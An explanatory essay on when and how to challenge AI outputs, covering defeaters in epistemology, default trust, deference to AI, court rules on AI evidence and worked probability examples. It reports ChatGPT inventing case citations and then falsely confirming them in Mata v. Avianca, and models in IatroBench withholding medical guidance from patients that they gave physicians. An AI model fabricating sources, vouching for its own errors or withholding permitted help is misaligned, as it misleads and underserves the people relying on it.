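# When and how to challenge what an AI system says

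## What a challenge to an AI output is

A challenge to an AI output is a stated reason for relying on it less, or not at all. The output might be an answer to a question, a score for a job applicant, a mathematical proof, or a recommendation to refuse a loan. Philosophers have long asked which reasons should make a person weaken or give up a belief, and much of their vocabulary applies to AI outputs. AI adds difficulty because people who receive an output often have no independent way to check it, and the system's developers usually cannot trace how it was produced.

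### How a learned model produces an output

People write the rules in a conventional program. A payroll program deducts a certain percentage because a programmer typed it in, and anyone who doubts a payslip can look up the rule. Most current AI systems are instead built around a model, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which no person chooses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, developers feed the model examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. A language model's basic task is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This first stage of training, called pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

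Post-training then turns the text predictor into something useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward outputs that people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they reward answers that pass a check, such as solutions to mathematics or programming problems. The difference matters to someone challenging an output because people can prefer a wrong answer. Developers also describe what they want in plain language. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written a document it calls a constitution, which Claude uses to generate training conversations and rank possible responses. The document shapes the model's weights through those examples, but no one can tell from the document which computation will produce a given answer.

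Nobody wrote the rule that leads from a particular question to a particular answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies a model learns are encoded in the billions of computations behind every word, and are "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

A trained model calculates probabilities. A spam filter, for example, might assign a 90% probability to "spam" and 10% to "not spam" (Huyen, 2024). A language model does the same for every token it could write next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the choice usually involves chance, the same question can produce different answers. Answers can vary even when the software always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports an experiment in which one model received the request "Tell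 me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times under that setting and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". They differed because the server groups requests differently depending on its load, which changes the order in which the chips add and round numbers. Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City, so a difference between two runs does not by itself show that either is wrong.

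Many current systems also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without a chain of thought wrongly answered "sugar cube". A system with one considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly settled on the coffee bean. Both systems gave a reason for each line of the riddle. The first claimed that a white sugar cube looks dark once it is in coffee.

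### Outputs as claims

A challenge needs a target that can be right or wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model asserts anything, even when it outputs a plain sentence like "Feynman was born in Queens". Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, describe asserting something as representing oneself as believing it or having grounds for it. A pupil who reads a sentence aloud from a worksheet does neither, and so does not assert it. The paper *AI assertion* sets two conditions for assertion: the speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, and the people who deal with the speaker must be able to sanction it. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, denies that present models assert, because human assertion at its best depends on a speaker who cares about getting things right for the listener. Hattiangadi and Schoubye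 (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and argue that the outputs have no literal meaning, since models lack the intentions that meaning requires.

None of this rules out challenging outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them. Mallory (2023) compares chatbots to scientific instruments and measuring devices, and Almotahari suggests that they may be like reliable clocks, which people can learn from without being told anything. Someone can object to reading the time from a clock because it stopped an hour ago, even though the clock asserts nothing. Similarly, if the sceptics are right, a challenger cannot accuse a model of breaking its word but can still say that the output, taken as information, is wrong or poorly supported.

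A 90% spam score is a claim about probability, so one legitimate email with that score does not refute it, because about one in ten such emails should be legitimate. In practice, people turn scores into yes-or-no claims. *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022) discusses recruiters who receive a "suitability score" for each recorded job interview from a system sold by HireVue. A recruiter who reads a low score as "this candidate is unsuitable" is making a claim that can simply be false.

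A proof contains at least two claims. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, a system that translates a problem from ordinary language into the formal language Lean and develops a proof, while a separate program checks every step. The check determines whether the proof establishes the formal statement, but it does not test the second claim, that the statement captures the problem the mathematician had in mind. A reader commenting on Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) made the same point about formal verification in general: it can show that something matches what a person wrote down, but not that the person wrote down the right thing.

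A recommendation such as "reject this applicant" is an instruction, so it can't be true or false. But it rests on claims about the applicant and about what will happen if the employer accepts or rejects them. A challenger can dispute those claims, and if they turn out to be wrong, the recommendation loses its support.

### Truth and warrant

An output is true if things are as it represents them. It is warranted if the evidence available at the time supports it well enough for someone to rely on it. An output can have either property without the other. (Some philosophers use "warrant" for a stronger property, the one that turns a true belief into knowledge.)

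Buijsman and Veluwenkamp use the extreme case of an algorithm that flips a coin to choose between a claim and its denial. If the coin happens to pick the truth, the output is correct, and a user who trusts it comes to no harm this time. But the user had no more reason to accept that output than its opposite, and even a complete understanding of the algorithm would not provide one.

A belief can also be entirely reasonable but false. In their example, someone goes to the fridge for a carton of milk bought the day before, unaware that a thief has taken it. Users of a classifier that gets 90% of its test cases right are in a similar position. When a new case is much like the tested ones, they have good reason to believe the label, but it will still be wrong about one time in ten.

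Philosophers disagree about whether the person who went to the fridge for milk broke a norm of reasoning. On one popular view, people should act only on what they know, so this person did break a norm, though blamelessly. Others hold that justified belief is enough, in which case there was no breach. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out that on either view, conflicting information removes or reduces the justification for relying on the output. A challenge supplies such information, so it should be judged by the reasons available when someone makes it. Challenging the coin-flipping algorithm was therefore right even when the coin happened to give the correct answer.

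### Two kinds of evidence against an output

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* illustrates the two basic kinds, rebutting and undercutting evidence, with everyday examples. In the first, Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, but the field's owner tells her that there are no sheep in it. This is rebutting evidence because it gives her a reason to think her belief is false. In the second, a visitor to a factory sees widgets on an assembly line that look red, and the superintendent explains that red lamps are shining on them to reveal hairline cracks. The widgets may still be red, but the visitor has lost the reason for thinking so. This is undercutting evidence, which weakens the link between a claim and the truth without giving a reason to think the claim is false.

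Buijsman and Veluwenkamp apply the distinction to a classifier that labels video clips "cat" or "dog" from the picture alone. If the label is "cat" and a separate program detects barking on the soundtrack, the barking is rebutting evidence. If an analysis of the classifier shows that it gave most weight to patches of grass, that is undercutting evidence, and the animal could still be a cat.

The two challenges also call for different responses. Barking is a reason to think the animal is more likely to be a dog. The discovery about the grass returns the user roughly to what they believed before the classifier ran, so it doesn't justify concluding that the animal must be a dog.

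An undercutting challenge can be sound even when the output is true. In an example from Alvin Goldman, Henry drives through a town full of papier-mâché barn fronts and happens to look at one of its few real barns. He correctly believes it is a barn, but if a passenger told him about the fakes, he would have good reason to stop relying on a glance from the road.

People often challenge a claim and its source at the same time. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles at its highest level of certainty. Stanislav Petrov, the officer who had to report the alert to his command, judged it a false alarm after five minutes. His reasons included the implausibility of the claim, since he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and his distrust of the system. Ground radar had detected nothing, but this was weak evidence of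 a false alarm because radar could not have detected missiles that early. The system had reacted to sunlight reflected off the tops of clouds.

### What is not a challenge

A challenge to an AI output gives a reason to doubt that particular output. Suppose a recruiter receives a score of 40 for a recorded interview. "The sound cut out halfway through this interview" is a challenge to the score. "What does 40 measure?" is a request for clarification. The answer may give the recruiter grounds for a challenge, but the question itself is no reason to trust the score less. A recruiter who ignores all the scores and watches the recordings has refused to use the system. That may be sensible, but the recruiter loses useful advice when the system is good, and Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite research in which people followed algorithmic advice less than they should have. "No employer should rank people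 by a recording" is an objection to the system's purpose, and it would still apply if every score were accurate.

An objection to a system's purpose is sometimes hard to separate from a challenge to its outputs, because one complaint can contain both. For example, researchers once built a system to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Someone may object that nobody should build such a system, however accurate it is. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out that there is no scientific evidence that faces carry this information, which counts as undercutting evidence against every output the system gives.

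Bias is a harder case. If a hiring system recommends a man and rejects a woman with the same qualifications, the first complaint is moral, that sex should not affect the decision. This does not show that the rejection is mistaken as a prediction. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp argue that what such systems try to estimate, employability or the risk of fraud, typically does not causally depend on sex or nationality, so a score that varies with them has probably picked up a correlation that does not reflect the world. They say only that it is plausible that biased systems are generally less accurate. To show that a particular score is wrong as well as unfair, a challenger needs that premise to hold for the system in question.

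### Evaluators, users and people affected

An evaluator tests or grades a system, usually working with many outputs at once and often with the correct answers available. Evaluators inside a company have access to a lot of information about the system. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a published account of the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic reports testing several snapshots saved during training and a version without safeguards, and analysing the model's internals. Outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, also assessed the model. Most outsiders have much less information, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are developed and evaluated. An evaluator wants to change the system or other people's estimate of its reliability. A single wrong answer matters to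 an evaluator mainly as a sign of how many others there may be.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp call a user "epistemically dependent" on a system when the user cannot easily verify its outputs independently. For example, recruiters could in principle watch the interview recordings themselves, but they often have too little time. Experience helps only so much, because recruiters never find out how the good candidates the system rejected would have done. Even knowing roughly how reliable the system is overall does little to help them decide whether it is right about a particular candidate.

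Sometimes the evidence exists but the user cannot get at it. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed 290 people. The ship's system first identified the plane correctly as civilian. It then labelled the plane "military" because an operator had forgotten to reset the system's range, and it picked up a different aircraft at a nearby Iranian base. The log of commercial flights would have been rebutting evidence, and a warning about the range would have been undercutting evidence. But the ship's sharp turns had scattered the log's pages around the command centre, and the data showing that the plane was climbing, not descending to attack, appeared on screens far from the one that tracked its path. Users challenge an output to get the decision at hand right, and other people are responsible for repairing the model.

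The person affected by a decision may never see the score behind it, but knows things that neither the evaluator nor the user does. Some American systems that estimated how employable benefits claimants were used only their occupation, education, employment history and county. Such an estimate leaves out programming skills that a claimant learned outside school. It is also probably too high for a claimant who can work only a few hours a week because they look after a relative. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recommend giving such people a way to submit the missing information as rebutting evidence. People affected by a decision want the decision itself changed, so their challenge is often a contestation, a demand that someone review the decision and correct it. From 2013, an algorithm at the Dutch tax agency gave benefits applications a risk score and labelled some as potentially fraudulent. An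 honest applicant with that label wants the agency to remove it and pay the benefit, however accurate the algorithm is for everyone else.

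## Default acceptance and the burden of proof

When an honest applicant disputes a fraud label, either the agency must show that the label deserves belief, or the applicant must show that it doesn't. A person reading a chatbot's answer faces the same choice on a smaller scale. They can accept the answer until they find a reason against it, or withhold belief until they find something that supports it. The choice matters most when there is little evidence either way, because the starting policy then determines whether people accept the output.

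### Default and challenge

In his 1946 essay "Other Minds", the philosopher J. L. Austin imagined someone who reports a goldfinch in the garden and, when asked how they know, mentions its red head. A critic can properly object that woodpeckers have red heads too, because this names a possibility that the evidence leaves open. A critic who keeps repeating "that's not enough" but cannot say what is missing gives the speaker nothing to answer. "Enough is enough," Austin wrote; "it doesn't mean everything." The speaker doesn't have to prove that the bird isn't stuffed unless there is some special reason to suspect that it is.

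Michael Williams's *Problems of Knowledge* (2001) defends a general account of justification that he calls "default and challenge". On this account, people may hold many beliefs without first defending them, but they lose that entitlement when someone raises a well-founded doubt that they cannot answer. Williams rejects the "prior grounding" view, on which people must have grounds for a belief before they are justified in holding it, and a challenger may ask for those grounds without giving any reason. The grounds are usually beliefs too, so the challenger can ask again, and the questions end only if the speaker argues in a circle or stops at an arbitrary assumption. Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) gives a similar account of conversation, in which a challenge is itself a claim that the challenger may have to defend.

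Perception is the standard example of default acceptance. Many philosophers hold that if something looks red to you and you have no reason to think otherwise, you may believe it is red. Graf (2025), in *The No Defeater Clause*, calls this prima facie justification, which a defeater can remove. Philosophers disagree about whether a defeater needs support of its own. Jennifer Lackey thinks that even an unfounded doubt can defeat a belief, because holding both is incoherent. Graf thinks the right response to the incoherence is to drop the doubt. If Graf is right, a user with a nagging but groundless feeling that an AI's answer is wrong has no reason to give the answer up.

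"It could be wrong" is also a weak challenge because it applies equally to every output. Someone who relies on a classifier that has been right 90% of the time already expects about one label in ten to be wrong, so pointing out that it makes mistakes gives them no reason to trust the next label less. Checking may still be sensible without a specific reason for doubt. A nurse might look up a dose before giving an injection simply because looking it up takes seconds and a mistake could kill the patient.

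A draft rule for American federal courts has the same structure. It covers deepfakes, which are realistic images or recordings fabricated with AI. Under draft Rule 901(c), published in Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, a party who calls a recording a deepfake must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is one. Only then must the other side show that the recording is more likely than not authentic. The advisory committee's note cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which the court excluded a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message. The defence had made no effort to connect the demonstration to the messages in the case. The committee is keeping the draft in reserve, partly because only fifteen judges who answered a survey reported having dealt with deepfake issues.

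People who accept claims by default are still responsible for looking for problems. Graf discusses Hilary Kornblith's example of Pete, a stubborn young physicist who presents a pet hypothesis at a conference and misses a devastating objection because he barely listens to his critics. Kornblith concludes that Pete's belief is unjustified because his ignorance of the objection is his own fault. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman reply that such failings are moral or professional, and that justification depends only on the evidence a person has. Graf finds their reply unconvincing because ignoring critics also makes Pete's beliefs less likely to be true.

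What people should have known depends on what they could easily have found out. Graf imagines an unopened letter with news of a friend's whereabouts. A person should have read the letter if it was on their desk, but is not to blame if it was still at the post office. Similarly, a doctor who never opened a diagnostic system's manual should have known about a weakness described in it, but could not have known about a defect that the manufacturer kept secret.

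### Whether language models get the default

Neither Williams nor Brandom gives every claim from every source this default status. Philosophers have long disputed whether it covers what other people say. Tyler Burge argued in 1993 that people may accept what others present as true unless they have stronger reasons not to. David Hume thought people need experience of how often such reports are right before accepting them. Moti Mizrahi holds that language models deserve no default trust.

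One reason to take the stricter view is that a model's writing style is a poor guide to whether it is right. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) cites research in which users treated fluent and confident writing as a sign of credibility even when it did not reflect how well the claims were supported. Its main legal example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two American lawyers filed a document citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented, with plausible names, quotations and summaries. When others questioned whether the cases existed, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT, which replied that they were real. The court sanctioned both lawyers and their firm.

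Someone who favours default trust can accept all of this. Chatbots are now well known for inventing citations, which is a specific reason to check any citation they give. The two sides disagree only about questions on which a model has no known weakness. Even there, someone who rejects default trust can still rely on a model that has done well on questions similar to the user's, just as people rely on thermometers because manufacturers test them. But models can do very well on one task and fail unexpectedly on a closely related one, so a good record on the first is weak evidence of how they will do on the second. Mizrahi's position is therefore safer for tasks that nobody has tested.

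### The track-record argument

A system with an excellent record raises the opposite problem, since its users may have no business disagreeing with it. Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski developed an argument of this kind about human authorities, and Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies it to AI. In full, it runs as follows:

1. Over some class of questions, the system is right more often than the user.
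2. The present question belongs to that class.
3. The user cannot tell in which cases the system is wrong.
4. A user who sometimes overrides the system will therefore reject more correct answers than wrong ones.
5. So a user who wants true beliefs should adopt the system's answer and set their own reasons aside.

On the view Lange calls "AI Preemptionism", the system's output replaces the user's own reasons, so those reasons no longer count. This is stronger than advising the user to give the system a lot of weight.

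The third premise usually goes unstated, but the argument depends on it. Suppose a system answers 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, a doctor answers 800 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 230 questions, with the system right on 190 and the doctor right on 40. If the doctor overrides the system in a random half of the disagreements, 95 correct answers will be lost and 20 gained, so the number of correct answers will fall from 950 to 875. But suppose that in 30 of the disagreements the doctor knows something the system was missing, and is right in 25 of them. Overriding the system in only those 30 cases raises the number of correct answers to 970.

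The doctor's opinion is useful even when it should not change the answer. In this example, when the doctor and the system agree, they are right about 99% of the time, but when they disagree, the system is right only about 83% of the time. A doctor who ignored their own opinion would be 95% confident in both cases and would miss a good reason to order another test.

### Lange's objections

Lange accepts that some AI systems could count as "artificial epistemic authorities", meaning sources that are much better placed than the user to answer questions in some field, and that the user correctly recognises as such. He denies that the answers of such a system should therefore replace the user's own reasons, using three objections that philosophers had already made about human experts.

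An authority can overlook something that a layperson knows. Lange thinks AI makes this problem worse, because users who see a system succeed repeatedly but cannot see how it works tend to assume it has already taken their own information into account. A user who knows something the system doesn't can sometimes tell when it is wrong, which contradicts the third premise.

Another objection, which Lackey raised about human communities, is that people can learn to trust a bad authority and then be unable to find out that it is bad. Lange argues that AI systems can also shape what their users see, and that they lack the signs that help people catch a failing expert, such as hesitation or visible reasoning. He overstates the lack of signs in language models, which often express doubt and write out their reasoning, although that reasoning may not reflect how they reached the answer. The objection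 does not refute the track-record argument, because a bad authority fails that argument's first premise, but it shows why users need to keep some independent way of testing the premise.

The last objection is that a doctor who replaces their own diagnosis with a system's unexplained one loses the reasons for the old view and gains none that they understand for the new one. Defenders of replacement can answer that the system's track record is a reason, and often a better one. But the doctor can't tell from a track record which symptom mattered, so it won't help them notice when a later symptom makes the diagnosis doubtful.

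### When to stop deferring

Lange instead proposes a total-evidence view, on which the user weighs the AI's output together with their own reasons. This ordinarily leads to the same action as replacement, because Lange still tells users to defer to a recognised authority by default. The actions differ in four situations, where he says the user should withhold or reconsider deference.

**Domain mismatch** occurs when a question falls outside the field in which the system was validated. Suppose a hospital runs a six-year-old's chest X-ray through a system tested only on adults. The doctor can't infer from its record with adults how often it is right about children, so the second premise of the track-record argument has no support. This condition is easy to apply here because the tests had a clear boundary, but it is much harder to apply to a general chatbot. Someone who asks about an obscure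 tax rule can't easily tell whether the model's good results on law exams are evidence that it will get that rule right. Lange accepts that few current systems meet his standard for an authority, and names narrow medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation among those that come close.

Karnatak and colleagues describe an audit by Wilson and Caliskan of three language models that match résumés to job descriptions. They changed only the names on 554 résumés and compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of the comparisons by race, and favoured white men in all 27 comparisons between white men and Black men. A recruiter who learns this should stop treating the models' rankings as neutral evidence, even for candidates near the top, who may be there because others were unfairly ranked lower. But the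 audit does not show that any low-ranked candidate is better than the person above them.

**A comparable authority disagrees.** Suppose a radiologist and an AI system are each right on 95% of similar scans, and only one of them reports a tumour. They cannot both be right and their records favour neither, so the patient needs another test. A trainee who is right 80% of the time is not a comparable authority, but their disagreement should still make the hospital less confident in the system. The two authorities must also be separate sources. The lawyer in *Mata* had only one source, because he asked ChatGPT to confirm its own citations. Even a second chatbot may repeat the first one's mistake if both learned from the same web pages.

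**Evidence the system probably did not consider.** A system reads a patient's record and recommends amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The patient then mentions a severe reaction to penicillin on a recent trip abroad, which is not in the record. The doctor should either add the information and run the system again or weigh it against the recommendation, as Lange suggests. Suppose instead that the doctor wants to override the system because the patient smokes, which the record already lists. The system may have given smoking the wrong weight, but it had the information, so this condition does not apply. A doctor can often check what went into a system without understanding what happened inside it.

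A doctor's impression that a patient "looks unwell" is a harder case, because nobody may know whether the blood tests already capture what the doctor noticed. Lange's wording requires only that the system plausibly did not consider the evidence, and a confident user can nearly always think of something that qualifies. On yes-or-no questions, overriding the system improves accuracy only if the user is right in more than half of those overrides. Users who override often should therefore keep track of how often they turn out to be right.

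### What a system must give its users

Users cannot apply Lange's conditions if the signs of trouble never reach them. Karnatak and colleagues therefore put requirements on the system. They ask what it must provide, at the moment someone reads an output, for reliance on that output to be warranted. Accuracy is a precondition in their account, and they add three requirements, all of them necessary:

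- *Epistemic humility*: the system communicates the limits of its competence in a way that users can act on, and keeps doing so when they ask it to confirm an answer.
- *Epistemic access*: users can inspect the basis of an output, question it and contest it in practice.
- *Resistance to epistemic injustice*: the system does not discount people's knowledge, or their need for guidance, because of who they are.

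Doing better on one requirement cannot make up for failing another. In *Mata*, ChatGPT failed on humility when it presented invented cases without warning, and again when it said they were real. Testing only its first answers would have missed the second failure.

A system can cite real sources without giving the reader evidence for its claim. Karnatak and colleagues discuss a study by Magesh and colleagues, who tested three commercial legal research tools and found that they gave hallucinated answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of these answers cited real cases that did not support the claim. Such errors are harder to catch than invented cases because a lawyer has to read the case, not just search for it.

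Their example for the third requirement is IatroBench, a set of medical questions that tests whether AI models withhold help that people need. In 22 scenarios, the researcher presented the same clinical facts in a question from a patient or from a physician. The five models compared gave more complete guidance when the question appeared to come from a physician. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed advice on safely reducing a dose, while a patient asking about the same problem received a generic referral. The patient could not tell whether the model lacked the answer or was withholding it.

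Even an honest "I can't answer that" may mislead users. AVA-AI, a research assistant used by more than 2,200 professionals, declined 40–70% of questions when its library held about 50 reports, and users concluded that it wasn't very capable. After the library grew to more than 4,000 World Bank reports, AVA-AI declined fewer than 10%, and users began to take a refusal as a sign that the evidence was missing.

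Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose similar requirements in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They write that trustworthy AI agents must show competence, "robust falsifiability" and epistemically virtuous behaviour. But Karnatak and colleagues' requirements for warrant are very demanding. Suppose a hospital has tested a scanner on thousands of similar patients, and it is almost always right. A doctor who knows this seems to have good grounds for relying on its next result, even if the scanner offers no way to question that result. The requirements are more convincing as a list of what designers should provide so that users can discover and challenge errors. Karnatak and colleagues also don't specify how much humility or access is enough in a given setting, so an evaluator who applies their framework has to set the thresholds.

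### The English presumption and the Horizon cases

Courts must assign the burden of proof, because one side has to lose if neither produces evidence. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 put the burden on the party using a computer record, who had to show that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the record. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that it served no useful purpose. Courts then applied to computers an older presumption that mechanical instruments are working properly.

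That same year, the Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster who ran the branch, and often prosecuted them. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters in cases that relied on Horizon data. At her trial in 2010, Seema Misra blamed Horizon for the shortfall in her branch. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

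In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and in April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. The appeal judges criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate the system properly and to disclose what it knew about its faults. They also found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating every shortfall as a real loss that the subpostmaster had to explain. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions in 2024.

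The presumption was only one cause of these convictions, since it gives way to evidence of a fault. Such evidence existed, but Fujitsu, which ran Horizon, and the Post Office held most of it. A subpostmaster could say that the figures were wrong but could not identify the bug responsible, so a court could treat a true complaint as an unsupported claim that the system might be wrong. Default acceptance is fair only if challengers can get the information they need to make a good challenge. For Horizon, a conventional program, this meant error logs and records of known bugs. For a learned model, it would also have to include test results, because reading the weights would not normally reveal a fault. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

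### Proposed Rule 707

Under Rule 702, American federal courts require expert witnesses to show that their methods, including any AI tools they rely on, are reliable. The rule does not clearly apply when someone other than an expert witness presents an AI system's output, such as an employee who runs a facial recognition system and reports the match without knowing how the system works. Proposed Rule 707 would require the party offering such output to show that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case.

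The committee released a first version for public comment in August 2025 and revised it in May 2026. Under the revision, the party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the draft note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether the tests resemble the case at hand, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party has not shown reliability. An expert could still establish reliability by explaining how the system was trained and showing a low error rate, which is close to the reliabilist view that a good enough record can make up for opacity.

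The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because existing rules on experts already handle sophisticated computer analysis, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Other critics feared the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", Law360 reported in *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her reply to the second objection is persuasive, because parties who can already use an AI output without showing that it is reliable gain nothing from a rule that requires them to show it.

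Most commenters thought the first version was too broad because it covered all "machine-generated" evidence. The revised version covers only artificial intelligence, which it defines as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. That definition would probably exclude a ledger like Horizon's, which added up transactions. So even if England adopted the revised rule word for word, it might not protect people in the same position as the subpostmasters.

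On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to send the revised rule out for comment. It planned to consult technical experts and lawyers first, at a meeting on 15 October, according to Lexvisio. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that any version of the rule was by then more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

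Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes a different solution in an article abstracted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Witnesses generally cannot testify about what another person told them, because that is hearsay, and Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. The existing exceptions would then help courts decide which AI statements to admit. The committee doubts that the present hearsay rule fits AI, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, which is impossible with an AI process. But hearsay law already admits some statements by people who never appear in court, so Bellin's proposal would not always require cross-examination. Bellin writes that nothing in the rules as they stood in October 2026 squarely prevented a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT had concluded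 that the defendant was guilty.

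## Evidence that the output is false

The most direct reason to stop relying on an output is evidence that it is false. The stronger the evidence, the more users should doubt the output. If an AI system reports that a company has paid all its invoices, one unpaid invoice proves the report false, but an accountant's vague memory of one may justify only a second check.

### A definition

The standard definition of rebutting evidence comes from the philosopher John Pollock. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) discusses reasons that create a presumption in favour of a conclusion without guaranteeing it. If P is such a reason for believing Q, a rebutting defeater is any reason for denying Q. For an AI output, P is the fact that the system returned the output, and Q is what the output claims.

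Matthew Kotzen's version, which Buijsman and Veluwenkamp quote, uses probabilities. Call the claim H, the evidence for it (here, the output) E, and the new information D. D is rebutting evidence if it meets two conditions:

- p(H | D) < p(H): learning D makes the claim less probable for someone who has not seen the output.
- p(H | E & D) < p(H | E): learning D makes the claim less probable for someone who has seen the output.

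The red lamps shining on the factory's widgets meet only the second condition. Someone who has not looked at a widget learns nothing about its colour from the lamps, so the lamps are undercutting evidence but not rebutting evidence.

A missed payment can fail the test in the opposite way. By itself, it makes a loan applicant less likely to repay. But suppose a lender's model uses payment history, and 95% of the applicants it labels "will repay" do so, whether or not they have missed a payment. A loan officer who has seen that label has no reason to put the chance of repayment below 95% because the applicant missed a payment.

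### How much the evidence counts

Suppose an AI system reads children's medical notes and reports whether each child has had a measles vaccine. A clinic tests it on 2,000 children, half of them vaccinated, and it is right for 95% of each group. It reports "vaccinated" for 950 vaccinated children and 50 unvaccinated ones, so the odds that a "vaccinated" report is true are 19 to 1.

A nurse looks up one of these children in a vaccine registry and finds no entry. Suppose the registry has no entries for unvaccinated children and is missing entries for 2% of vaccinated ones. A missing entry is then 50 times as likely if the system's claim is false as if it is true. Entries are missing for 19 of the 950 vaccinated children and all 50 unvaccinated ones, so the probability that this child is vaccinated falls to 19 in 69, or about 28%.

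Now suppose the nurse has no registry, but the child's father says the child never had the vaccine, and parents are right about this 90% of the time. Parents would say this about 95 of the 950 vaccinated children and 45 of the 50 unvaccinated ones. Of those 140 children, 95, or about 68%, were vaccinated, so the system is still more likely to be right than the father.

In general, the new odds that a claim is true are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and divided by its probability if the claim is false. The results here assume that half of the children are vaccinated, that the system is equally accurate for vaccinated and unvaccinated children, that this child is similar to the ones in the test, and that the sources make their mistakes independently. If 90% of children were vaccinated, the nurse should still think, after finding the same missing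 registry entry, that the system had about a 77% chance of being right.

Dutant and Littlejohn, in *Defeaters as Indicators of Ignorance*, distinguish partial defeaters, which lower the support for a belief, from full defeaters, which leave too little support for the belief to be rational. The father's memory could be either kind, depending on how much confidence the nurse needs. If an extra dose would do little harm, 68% is too low to justify skipping the vaccine.

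Prakken and Horty's *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument* reports that in Pollock's work of the mid-1990s, a defeater weaker than its target had no effect. The father's denial would therefore have left the nurse's confidence at 95%, even though 45 of the 140 children in this position are unvaccinated. From 2002 Pollock explored the idea that weaker defeaters still reduce support, which fits these numbers better.

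Pollock never accepted that justification follows the laws of probability. One of his arguments was that if it did, people would have been as justified in believing Fermat's Last Theorem before Andrew Wiles proved it as after, because mathematical truths have probability 1. This is a problem for putting odds on mathematical claims, but it doesn't affect vaccine records, where a clinic can count how often each source is right. Verheij also shows, in *Arguments and Their Strength*, how standard probability theory can represent Pollock's reasons and defeaters.

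When two equally reliable sources disagree, Pollock thinks people should withhold belief, as when Smith says it is raining and Jones says it is a fine day. The odds calculation gives a slightly different answer. The two reports cancel out and leave the earlier odds unchanged, so someone in a desert town who hears both should still expect a dry day. Pollock adds that deciding what to do is a separate matter. People can reasonably choose at random between two equally good picnic sites, but not between treatments for two equally likely diseases if the wrong treatment could be worse than none.

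### What makes it strong

Rebutting evidence is strongest when it would rarely turn up if the claim were true. If the registry missed 20% of vaccinated children instead of 2%, a missing entry would be only five times as likely for an unvaccinated child as for a vaccinated one, and the probability that the child was vaccinated would be 79% instead of 28%.

The strength of the evidence also depends on whether it is independent of the system. Suppose the father and the system often make the same mistakes because both rely on letters from the same clinic. Each is still right as often as before, but the father now corrects only 20 of the system's 50 wrong reports of "vaccinated", so he must wrongly contradict it in 70 cases where it is right. When he denies a report, the system now has a 78% chance of being right. If he made all of the system's mistakes and some more of his own, he could never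 correct it, and his denial would be no evidence that the system was wrong. The same applies to asking a second language model, since different models can share errors.

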